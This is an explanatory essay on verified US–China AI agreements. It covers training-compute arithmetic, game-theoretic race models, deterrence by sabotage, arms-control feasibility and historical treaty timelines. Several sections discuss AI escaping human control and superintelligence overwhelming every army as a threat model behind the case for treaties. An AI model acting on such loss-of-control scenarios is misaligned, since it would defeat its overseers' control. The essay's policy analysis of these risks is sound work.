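# Verified International AI Agreements as a Route to Safe AGI: Early Recognition, Trust and Verification

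## The proposal and its terms

In a verified international AI agreement, states accept common rules on how they build or use artificial intelligence and give one another the means to check compliance. No such agreement yet covers the most capable AI systems. Many researchers, and some heads of AI companies, think that very advanced AI can be safe only under such an agreement. They usually add that most of the tools for checking compliance are not fully developed, so governments that wait until the danger is obvious to everyone may have few tools to check with.

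### Models, chips and FLOP

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. People often confuse the two, but the difference matters for the argument. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on rivalry between the United States and China, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reason only about superintelligence. They say a state might benefit from AGI gradually by spreading it through its economy, whereas a sudden jump to superintelligence could give one state a decisive military advantage. Their conclusions may not apply to AGI. In White House texts from 2026, "super intelligence" simply means AI, because President Trump dislikes the word "AI" and prefers this phrase, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

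Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that some writers instead use the phrase for any model above a fixed level of dangerous capability. They expect checking to be much easier if only the current leaders matter. As methods improve, more and more developers can reach a fixed level, which leaves more of them to check.

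Such a model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until the output improves. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both take place on AI chips, which are processors built for enormous volumes of parallel arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Developers usually keep them by the thousand in data centres. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work points out that most chips that run models can also train them, so a state's claim that it uses its chips only for inference does not prove that it isn't training models. Proposals for agreements concentrate on chips because they are physical objects, which inspectors can count more easily than algorithms or data.

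A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP is the usual measure of the size of a training run:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Running 10,000 chips at 40% of capacity for 90 days would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the rated speed of an H100. The calculation is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds. The 40% allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data or for one another. Scher and Thiergart use 40% as an example for training and 20% for inference, and add that companies generally do not publish the real numbers.

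The factors can substitute for one another. A thousand chips would reach the same total in 900 days, and 100,000 chips would reach it in nine, so a limit on chips and a limit on FLOP do not restrict the same activities. Compute is a usable proxy for capability, but the capability that a given total produces rises as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that these methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

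### The argument in six steps

1. Advanced AI poses a danger that rival states and firms share.
2. A state or firm that slows down alone may lose ground without removing the danger.
3. Rivals will hold back only if each has assurance that the others are holding back too.
4. Assurance requires verification.
5. Verification tools, the institutions to run them and the working relations behind them take years to build.
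6. So the work must begin before the danger is acute.

The proposal described here is a reconstruction, since no single text makes the whole argument. Four works supply most of it, but each leaves something out. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments already want an agreement and ask how they would check it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, ask the same about a wider range of deals and warn that including a deal does not mean endorsing it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, come closest to joining danger, rivalry and verification in one argument. Katzke and Futerman supply the strategic logic but say little about lead times. The four works are not independent of one another, because Scher and Katzke both co-wrote the Harack report, and Miles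 Brundage worked on both that report and the RAND paper.

Baker and colleagues describe the shared danger as AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build or that escapes human control. They cite the history of arms control to argue that such extreme risks can lead even rivals to cooperate. They also concede that the comparison with nuclear war is debated and might or might not become the consensus view. Katzke and Futerman avoid that debate by starting from their opponents' assumption that superintelligence could overwhelm every rival army. They argue that anyone who wants to race for that reason must accept that losing control of such a system would also threaten its builder.

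The RAND paper illustrates the claim about slowing alone with a simple example. Suppose that carelessly built AI helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. If one state takes care and the others do not, it faces the same terrorists with a weaker AI industry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants a halt to superintelligence. Its technical governance team, for which Scher and Thiergart wrote, makes the stronger claim that if the leading country stops, the country in second place catches up and carries on.

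The strength of this argument depends on the size of the American lead. Scher and Thiergart concede that the United States could regulate its own companies without a treaty, at least for a while, if strict chip export controls and very strong security around model weights preserved its lead. The current lead may be too small for that. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

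The least controversial step is the claim that states want assurance before they bind themselves. Harack and colleagues state it as a general rule of international agreements. Baker and colleagues already see it in Washington, where lobbyists have argued that strict safety rules would give China the advantage, and in Beijing, which has backed away from its own stricter proposals. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race.

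It is less clear whether assurance always requires verification, and Harack and colleagues cite historical evidence on both sides. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. Yet they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Assurance therefore requires verification only where undetected cheating would be intolerable. Harack and colleagues think AI may well be such a case, given its potential strategic value.

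The years of preparation are the most concrete part of the argument and the easiest to exaggerate. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure monitoring processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips would take one to three years, and that designing new chips with stronger security and replacing enough of the old stock would take two to five. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They also think some monitoring hardware placed outside the chips might need only several months. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips almost at once if governments let them in.

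Without years of preparation, states can still verify much, but they have to admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites and perhaps show them code. More preparation would mostly let them prove compliance while revealing less. That matters a great deal politically, because states have often refused arms control when checking compliance meant exposing too much.

If the lead times are even roughly right, the case for starting research early holds even if a crisis would later create the political will to cooperate. Baker and colleagues observe that the September 11 attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis led to fairly quick and deep cooperation, even between enemies, but political will cannot replace a tested chip design. The case for signing limits early would need further support. Some of the industry now seems to accept the need for early research. According to Amodo's newsletter article *AI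 Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

### Trust before a treaty, or verification in place of trust

People who accept all six steps may still mean different things by them. Trust here means the belief that the other side prefers mutual restraint to exploiting one's own restraint. Some hold that trust must come first, and that American and Chinese officials need a long record of contact and small kept promises before either government would sign a treaty that limits its AI. Others hold that verification makes trust unnecessary. Amodo takes the second view, arguing that the two countries could pace AI "without having to naively trust one another", and Scher and Thiergart also write that verification allows meaningful coordination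 even when the parties substantially distrust each other.

The two versions imply different priorities for the next few years. If trust must come first, progress depends mainly on diplomacy, and work on verification hardware can wait. But engineers should start on that hardware now, whatever the state of relations, if verification can replace trust.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that verification might mainly serve to create initial trust, which then grows as each side sees the other comply. The checks could be far from perfect and still serve that purpose. They also consider a lack of political will a bigger obstacle than technology, and quote the arms-control scholar Allan Krass, who wrote in 1985 that verification can only assist a process founded on a shared recognition that the arms race is futile and dangerous.

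The claim that verification replaces trust seems right about good intentions but too strong otherwise. A government can accept an inspector's count without thinking well of its rival. But several of the proposed methods rely on a data centre that both sides have examined and believe to be free of hidden backdoors, and Scher and Thiergart warn that reaching such confidence might take years of collaboration. Officials and engineers from hostile states would have to do this work together before those methods could be used. The argument's fifth step therefore includes working relations as well as tools. The evidence on working relations is thinner, since the published lead times are for hardware.

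### What different agreements oblige

News reports use "agreement" for arrangements that have little in common. Four kinds come up repeatedly.

| Kind | What it obliges | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | Political support for stated aims | Later conduct, where the text is specific enough; never intentions |
| Confidence-building measure | A voluntary step such as a hotline or notification, with no limit on capabilities | Whether the channel works and whether messages arrive |
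| Company pledge | Whatever the company has promised, usually for as long as it keeps the promise in force | What the company publishes or lets outsiders examine |
| Binding treaty | Legal duties on the states that join | Whatever the treaty opens to inspection, plus what intelligence services find |

A declaration can help build a norm, but Harack and colleagues exclude statements of intent from their study because nobody can verify a state of mind. Katzke and Futerman consider a public promise to cooperate a weak commitment. A leader who breaks it loses credibility, which is a small loss if national survival is at stake.

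The clearest current example of a confidence-building measure is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up, along with a regular dialogue. These measures don't require either country to train a smaller model. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US,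 China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Company pledges can be more demanding on paper. Baker and colleagues list cases in which leading AI companies fell short of promises to invest in safety, or published safety frameworks with no real commitments. Even when a pledge is sincere, competitors may have no way to confirm it.

A binding treaty could go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, would cap training runs by FLOP and track AI chips to enforce the cap. But a treaty can be legally binding without being verifiable, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows. Harack and colleagues' test for verifiability is whether keeping or breaking a rule leaves evidence that the other side could in principle obtain. A ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP passes this test, but a duty to develop AI responsibly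 does not, even in a ratified treaty.

MIRI treats several of these instruments as stages. It recommends starting with transparency and confidence-building, then developing verification methods and gradually introducing binding commitments. The United States and China are at the beginning of that sequence. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

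## Why rivals who prefer restraint may still race

Two governments can both prefer a world without an AI race and still end up racing. Whether they do depends on how each ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard versions of this problem. In the tables below, they differ in only one payoff, which determines whether reassurance is enough or someone must also detect cheating.

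### A trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma

The first number in each cell is the payoff to the country choosing the row, and the second is its rival's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| Trust dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing. If its rival races, it gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing, so the best choice depends on what each country expects the other to do. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 4p for holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for racing. Holding back is at least as good as racing only if 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% will race even though it would prefer that both countries held back, and its rival may be making the same calculation.

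Restraint scores 1 point more than racing if the rival also restrains, and 2 points less if the rival races. The required confidence that the rival will restrain is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. A larger loss from restraining alone therefore raises this threshold, and a larger gain from shared restraint lowers it.

To get a prisoner's dilemma, change the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5.

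| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Race | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. A country would therefore race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Both countries end up with 2, although each would get 4 if both held back.

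Verification can make restraint the better choice. Suppose each side holds back unless it catches the other cheating, and catches a cheat in time with probability d. A caught cheat gets only 2, because the other side starts racing too. The expected payoff from cheating is then 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d. Keeping the agreement yields 4, so restraint is better once d exceeds 1/3. Treaty penalties for cheating would lower that threshold, and a larger prize would raise it. If undetected cheating were worth 20 instead of 5, d would have to exceed 8/9. The checks must also work in time, because a cheat who already has the decisive system when the inspectors arrive still gets the full prize.

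Some trust is still necessary. Assume that an honest country gets 2 if it catches its rival cheating and 0 if the cheating goes undetected. With d at 1/2, the country should restrain itself only if it thinks the rival is at least 2/3 likely to comply, the same threshold as in the first table. With d at 0.8, the threshold falls to about 22%. Imperfect checking turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, and better checking lowers the amount of trust required. On this arithmetic, people who want trust before a treaty and people who want verification instead of trust are disagreeing about how much of each is needed.

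### The case that superintelligence is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence makes sense only if the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage and governments know this. The advantage would have to come suddenly and defeat a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states care above all about survival. From these assumptions they derive three dangers, all of which a state would have to overcome to win.

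The first is war between great powers. A nuclear-armed state that expects a rival's superintelligence to undermine its deterrent has a reason to attack before the system exists. It might use cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, gambling that its rival would limit its response. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the state leading the race might avoid such an attack, and find none of them convincing. Its rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then there would be nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away. Or the rivals might think they could win, which implies a race so close that it leaves no time for safety. If rivals can steal the leading state's research and model weights, it loses its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

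Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, but they argue that it is more likely in the scenario racers imagine, where one system outclasses every army and every rival AI. Such a system would probably have improved very fast, perhaps by automating AI research. Control methods that worked on its predecessors might then fail, with little time to develop new ones, and competition would pull researchers away from that work.

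The last danger is concentration of power at home. Whoever controlled the winning system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A project run quickly and in secret would also leave little room for public oversight, so an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. The two countries probably weigh this danger differently. Leaders who already hold concentrated power may fear it less, though they too could lose that power to whoever runs the project.

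If all this is right, racing alone is worse than shared restraint, and the first table applies. Katzke and Futerman's own payoff table has 10 for shared restraint, 1 for a race, and 2 and 0 when only one side restrains. If the row player's number comes first, as is usual, the country that restrains alone gets the 2, so restraint is best whatever the rival does. The table describes a trust dilemma only if the column player's number comes first, which gives the 2 to the country that races alone. Restraint then has the higher expected payoff if a country thinks there is more than a 1/9 chance that its rival will restrain too.

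They argue from this gap between the good and bad outcomes that verification need not be close to perfect. That follows only if losing the race is not much worse than running it. If lone restraint is instead worth −40 and their other payoffs stay the same, the required confidence rises from 11% to 84%. Leaders who equate defeat with subjugation, and who think racing gives them a fair chance of avoiding it, have payoffs closer to these revised ones.

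Katzke and Futerman show how a state could decide to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build it. By the same logic, an agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision.

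The whole argument also depends on the leader gaining a decisive advantage, which the political scientist James Fearon doubts. He writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. A defender can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, hide or move its weapons, or choose among plans by tossing a coin in private. It could even smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. The attacker also could not test in advance whether a first strike would work perfectly. If he is right, states have much less reason to race or to bomb the leader. The danger of losing control of the AI would remain, and Fearon says he has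 no considered view on it.

This offers limited reassurance in practice, because leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were not technically feasible. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI while its rival feels insecure.

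### What the race models assume

Formal models of AI races go back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

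When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also accepts an extra ε of risk in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(e × n), capped at 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams brings it to zero.

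In the two-team example, knowledge of capabilities raises the chance of disaster from a half to two-thirds, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams know each other's. When capabilities are public, the leader skimps on safety if the runner-up is close behind. The teams in this model cannot make agreements, so its results are a reason for caution about transparency without agreed limits. Armstrong and colleagues suggest using coordination to move away from the dangerous equilibrium, and note that secrecy can damage trust. Inspections that confirm a rival's restraint provide different information from a leak about how close it is to winning.

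*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) replaces the teams with two identical countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for misuse, uncontrolled AI or war.

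When both keep to the baseline, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second gives the net gain from breaking ranks:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If the reward for accelerating exceeds the shared cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost exceeds the reward, the game is a trust dilemma, which here means the same as what economists call a coordination game. Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. The reward for accelerating is then 0.2 × 80 = 16, so a shared cost of 10 leaves a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 24 creates a trust dilemma. If its rival accelerates, a country should always accelerate too, because the shared cost falls on it anyway. A country should therefore hold back only if its confidence that its rival will do the same exceeds the reward divided by the cost, and 16/24 is again 2/3.

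Despite the study's title, its model does not settle which game the United States and China are playing. A decisive military advantage makes A − B enormous, and that alone pushes the model towards a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman would answer that whatever makes the prize so large makes the shared cost at least as large. Unlike Katzke and Futerman, Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent, but they note that linking them could change their results.

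AGI will probably not depend on a single decision, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them gets there. Ordinary economic returns along the way now matter. Let q be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Let C be each country's interim return when both hold back, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If countries commit to one pace throughout, shared restraint is stable when

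((1 − q)/q) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

In the example with a shared cost of 10, the term in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, interim returns must be 6 points higher under restraint than under racing. At 10%, a difference of about 0.7 is enough. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI is distant, which supports starting early. But C must still exceed F, and a country that accelerates alone may well earn more in the meantime from better products.

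Threats of retaliation relax that condition. Suppose both countries promise to race permanently after a single violation. If AGI is distant enough, shared restraint then holds as long as it brings both countries better interim returns than racing each other. But a country can retaliate only against a violation it notices, so this result depends on detection too.

These simplifications could make a race look more or less likely than it is. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI and that both governments see the same risks and rewards. In practice, one government may think the danger is exaggerated or expect the other to bear most of it. If latecomers can copy the leader cheaply, being first is worth less. The study cites signs that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models, which would also weaken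 the motive to race. More players would complicate the analysis. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), assumes that existential and systemic risks accumulate during the race and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation.

These models predict behaviour from a belief about the danger, without measuring the danger itself. Governments' views of the risk therefore matter as much as their views of each other.

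### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

Even if the danger is real and shared, an international agreement might not be the best answer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known advocate of having a coalition of democracies build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman summarise this position as the view that a race is inevitable, that attempts at cooperation may be dangerously naive, and that a democratic victory would protect the world from AI-enabled authoritarianism. Advocates add that a country well ahead of its rivals can use part of its lead to slow down and make its systems safe.

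Armstrong and colleagues' model gives that last point some formal support. When capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between them. With a large enough lead, the leader takes full precautions without any agreement. The strategy works best in this case, which fits Scher and Thiergart's concession that a well-protected American lead could temporarily replace a treaty.

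But the lead has to be large and lasting. Brundage cites RAND experts who found that frontier companies were years away from being able to stop sophisticated state hackers. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by computing power. The arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another paper in Kreps and colleagues' volume, also expect no substantial gap between the major powers. They point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which produced competitive models despite American chip controls. And if a country did build a lead that a rival had no hope of closing, that rival would have the most reason to attack, which is the first danger Katzke and Futerman describe.

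A national lead is also different from a lead for any one company. Several American developers compete with one another, and more competitors usually means more risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Brundage reports that companies had sometimes held models back for many months, but two years later outside testing before a release had shrunk to days or weeks. In their safety policies, as he described them in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said they might relax their safeguards if others did. Without domestic rules, American companies could use up the country's lead by competing with one another.

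Katzke and Futerman note that a country can stay ahead in technology generally without racing to build superintelligence. They considered this general lead the dominant aim in American politics in 2024. Such a lead could allow time for negotiation, but it would be a poor substitute for an agreement, because the second-placed country would still have to be persuaded to stop once that time ran out.

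### Deterring rivals by threatening their projects

A second alternative relies on mutual restraint without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from seizing a decisive lead by threatening to disable any rival project that gets too close to one.

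Deterrence by sabotage is attractive because it requires neither trust nor foreign inspectors. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat of sabotage can discourage racing just as detection under a treaty can. If a state that races alone expects at least a 1/3 chance that its rival will disable its project, leaving it with 2, it gains nothing by racing. The threat is believable because a state facing a decisive disadvantage would want to carry it out anyway. Katzke and Futerman suggest that once leaders understand the danger, fear of such a conflict may be enough to enforce restraint. Deterrence also has a decent record. As Mueller points out, wars between states have been rare over the past 80 years, despite plenty of hostility.

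Mueller's paper is about preventing attacks on AGI projects, and much of it explains why threats might not work. Small or deniable attacks, such as sabotage, hacking or assassination, are the easiest to launch and the hardest to deter by retaliation, but they may achieve less. A large strike would probably halt a project for longer, but it would risk a major war. Explicit red lines make a threat more credible, but they also show a rival how close it can safely come. A state that is losing might even welcome tit-for-tat sabotage if it lost its own weaker project but destroyed its rival's stronger one.

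Mutual deterrence also requires both sides to stay vulnerable. Mueller, citing Hendrycks and his co-authors, discusses leaving AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure a rival, but doubts that this would be simple. The American AI industry is large, partly redundant and mostly privately owned, and its owners have strong reasons to protect it against hackers and thieves. Nuclear vulnerability persists because missile defence is so hard and a few warheads do so much damage, but a state can make its AI less vulnerable by copying model weights and storing them elsewhere.

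Deterrence also requires knowing what a rival is doing. A state has to find the project, judge how far it has got and act before it succeeds, and a mistaken judgment could start a war over an ordinary data centre. Brundage would allow threats of military action in extreme cases, but only over a breach of safety standards that the parties had defined beforehand. Such a threat is much easier to distinguish from a surprise attack, but it requires much of the agreement that deterrence was supposed to replace. Sabotage seems more plausible as a backstop to agreed limits than as a substitute for them.

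### Domestic rules and modest international steps

Governments could also each regulate their own developers without agreeing to binding limits, and exchange warnings and information through confidence-building measures such as the American–Chinese incident channel. Brundage also lists joint research on AI safety, talks between companies' safety teams, visits to research facilities and advance notice of major model releases. None of this requires a ratified treaty, and domestic rules protect a country against accidents and misuse by its own companies even if no other country follows.

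Kreps makes perhaps the most ambitious case for being open about AI progress without limiting it. She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, uncertain period before AGI, when states misread one another's capabilities and intentions. Faster progress could therefore be safer if rivals could follow it through published test results and rough measures of computing power. AGI might then help leaders simulate crises and predict how an adversary would interpret a move. Participation would be voluntary, with no supranational body in charge.

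Her argument depends on a degree of openness that competition may destroy. She concedes that transparency creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens up alone may be at a disadvantage. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage, writing for the same volume, expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and thinks speed itself causes dangerous corner-cutting. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, showing rivals how close they are to each other can increase the risk.

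Other RAND researchers want to make countries more resilient however fast AI advances. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose strengthening the AI industry against disruption and preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes resilience and risk management central to a competitive national strategy. Such measures need no foreign partner and would help in almost any scenario, including one in which a treaty fails, though it is harder to see how they would help against an uncontrolled superintelligence.

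How much domestic rules achieve depends on whether one racing country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues assume that a single racing country imposes the full shared cost, so a country that holds back alone reduces its chance of being first without gaining any safety. This assumption is severe, and they acknowledge that two racers might create more risk than one. A country could then benefit from holding back alone, but only if this cut the shared cost by more than the reward for accelerating, 16 points in the example above.

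Confidence-building measures can be enough in a trust dilemma, where each government will hold back if it is sufficiently sure that its rival will too. They are not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a government would do better by racing even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, so something must also make cheating leave it worse off. The governments may move from one dilemma to the other as AI improves and their beliefs about it change, so modest measures that work today could fail later. That is a good reason to use these measures to prepare for verification rather than to replace it.

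### Whether arms control can work for AGI

According to its editors, contributors to Kreps and colleagues' volume broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. Vaynman and Volpe give the fullest explanation. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost identical, and because both armed forces and the wider economy depend on it. Inspectors would need deep access to distinguish military from civilian uses and tell whether a state was complying, but with AI so widely used, that access could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets. This is a severe form of the transparency–security tradeoff, in which information that proves compliance may also help a rival.

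They reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency for the same reason. An inspector who visits a nuclear power station learns little about a country's conventional forces. But checking a general-purpose AI model, they argue, would probably reveal its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it.

Katzke and Futerman draw on earlier work by the same two scholars and reach the opposite conclusion for superintelligence. They agree that controlling AI in general would fail. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence could be distinguished from most civilian work because it would need the very largest data centres, and that no economy can depend on a system that does not yet exist. They expect states to accept some leakage of secrets to avoid such a dangerous race.

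Much of this disagreement is about what an agreement would control. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI models in use, spread across thousands of products and weapons, while Katzke and Futerman describe the construction of a few exceptionally powerful ones. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs would avoid much of the dead zone, though perhaps not for long. Katzke and Futerman admit that these projects would become harder to tell apart from ordinary ones if developers could spread training over many smaller sites or find methods that need much less compute. Companies also already train frontier models for civilian customers, so a very large data centre is not in itself a sign of a military project.

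Brundage is an exception to the consensus the editors describe. He thinks checking every AI system would be infeasible, but checking frontier systems would be feasible because a few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are visible. He proposes common standards for human oversight, information security and access to dangerous knowledge, with a verification system modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates. States that complied could get access to new chips, and violators could lose it. He accepts that counting chips would not reveal what they compute, and that techniques for checking this need far more research.

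Vaynman and Volpe would try to keep military uses of AI recognisable and leave AI itself alone. Their proposed "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree to build military systems with detectable digital marks, separate hardware or decisions that auditors can follow. Members would deny military AI technology to states that did not adopt the rules. Companies might join to keep government customers or to avoid being shut out of markets. The American chemical industry had a similar incentive under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because exclusion could have cost it up to $600 million a year.

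Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel could work only if the first country to reach AGI did not gain a massive advantage with which to eliminate its adversaries. Any secret lead would have to be short, and the benefit from cheating small. Katzke and Futerman start from the opposite premise, that AGI would give a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing is so dangerous that every state should want an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe think such an advantage would make cheating so dangerous that no state would sign. Both could be right, in which case governments would badly want an agreement but be afraid to enter one without strong verification.

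Even under a successful cartel, a company could follow every rule and still train a civilian AI system that it could not control. The rules would only make it clear which weapons contain AI and make secret rearmament harder.

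## How earlier arms agreements came about

Governments have often wanted limits on a weapon but been afraid to sign them. Since 1945 they have sometimes signed anyway, in one case within a year of nearly going to war. Useful points of comparison between the cases are when leaders recognised the danger, how far they trusted each other, and what they could check.

| Agreement | First proposal | Signature | Entry into force | Years from proposal to force | Main means of checking |
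|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (all nuclear activity) | June 1946 | None | Never | – | International ownership and inspection |
| Hotline | April 1962 | June 1963 | June 1963 | 1.2 | Test messages |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9.5 | Remote sensors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11.4 | Inspectors in states without nuclear weapons |
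| SALT I (long-range missiles and missile defences) | January 1964 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 8.7 | Satellites |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 6.6 | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | September 1969 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 27.6 | Inspectors at military and industrial sites |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6.5 | Visiting and resident inspectors |
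| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 1.8 | Inspectors, data exchanges and satellites |

The starting dates involve some judgement. For example, the table counts SALT I from President Johnson's proposal to freeze missile numbers, but counting from his 1967 offer of talks would cut the wait to under six years.

### Early recognition and quick deals

American leaders understood the danger of nuclear weapons before any rival had them, but no agreement followed. In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union suspected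 that the plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly, and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before the controls began. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted that December, and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Trust was already scarce in 1946, and the Baruch Plan would have opened a closed Soviet society to more inspection than any later treaty did. It also would have required the Soviet Union, which was behind, to stop first. China could raise the same objection if the United States proposed an AI freeze while American companies were ahead.

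The hotline was much easier to agree on. The United States suggested a faster link between Moscow and Washington in April 1962. During the Cuban Missile Crisis that October, messages between the two capitals took hours to arrive, and the two governments signed a hotline agreement eight months later. The agreement required almost no trust, since a teleprinter line reveals no secrets and either side can test it.

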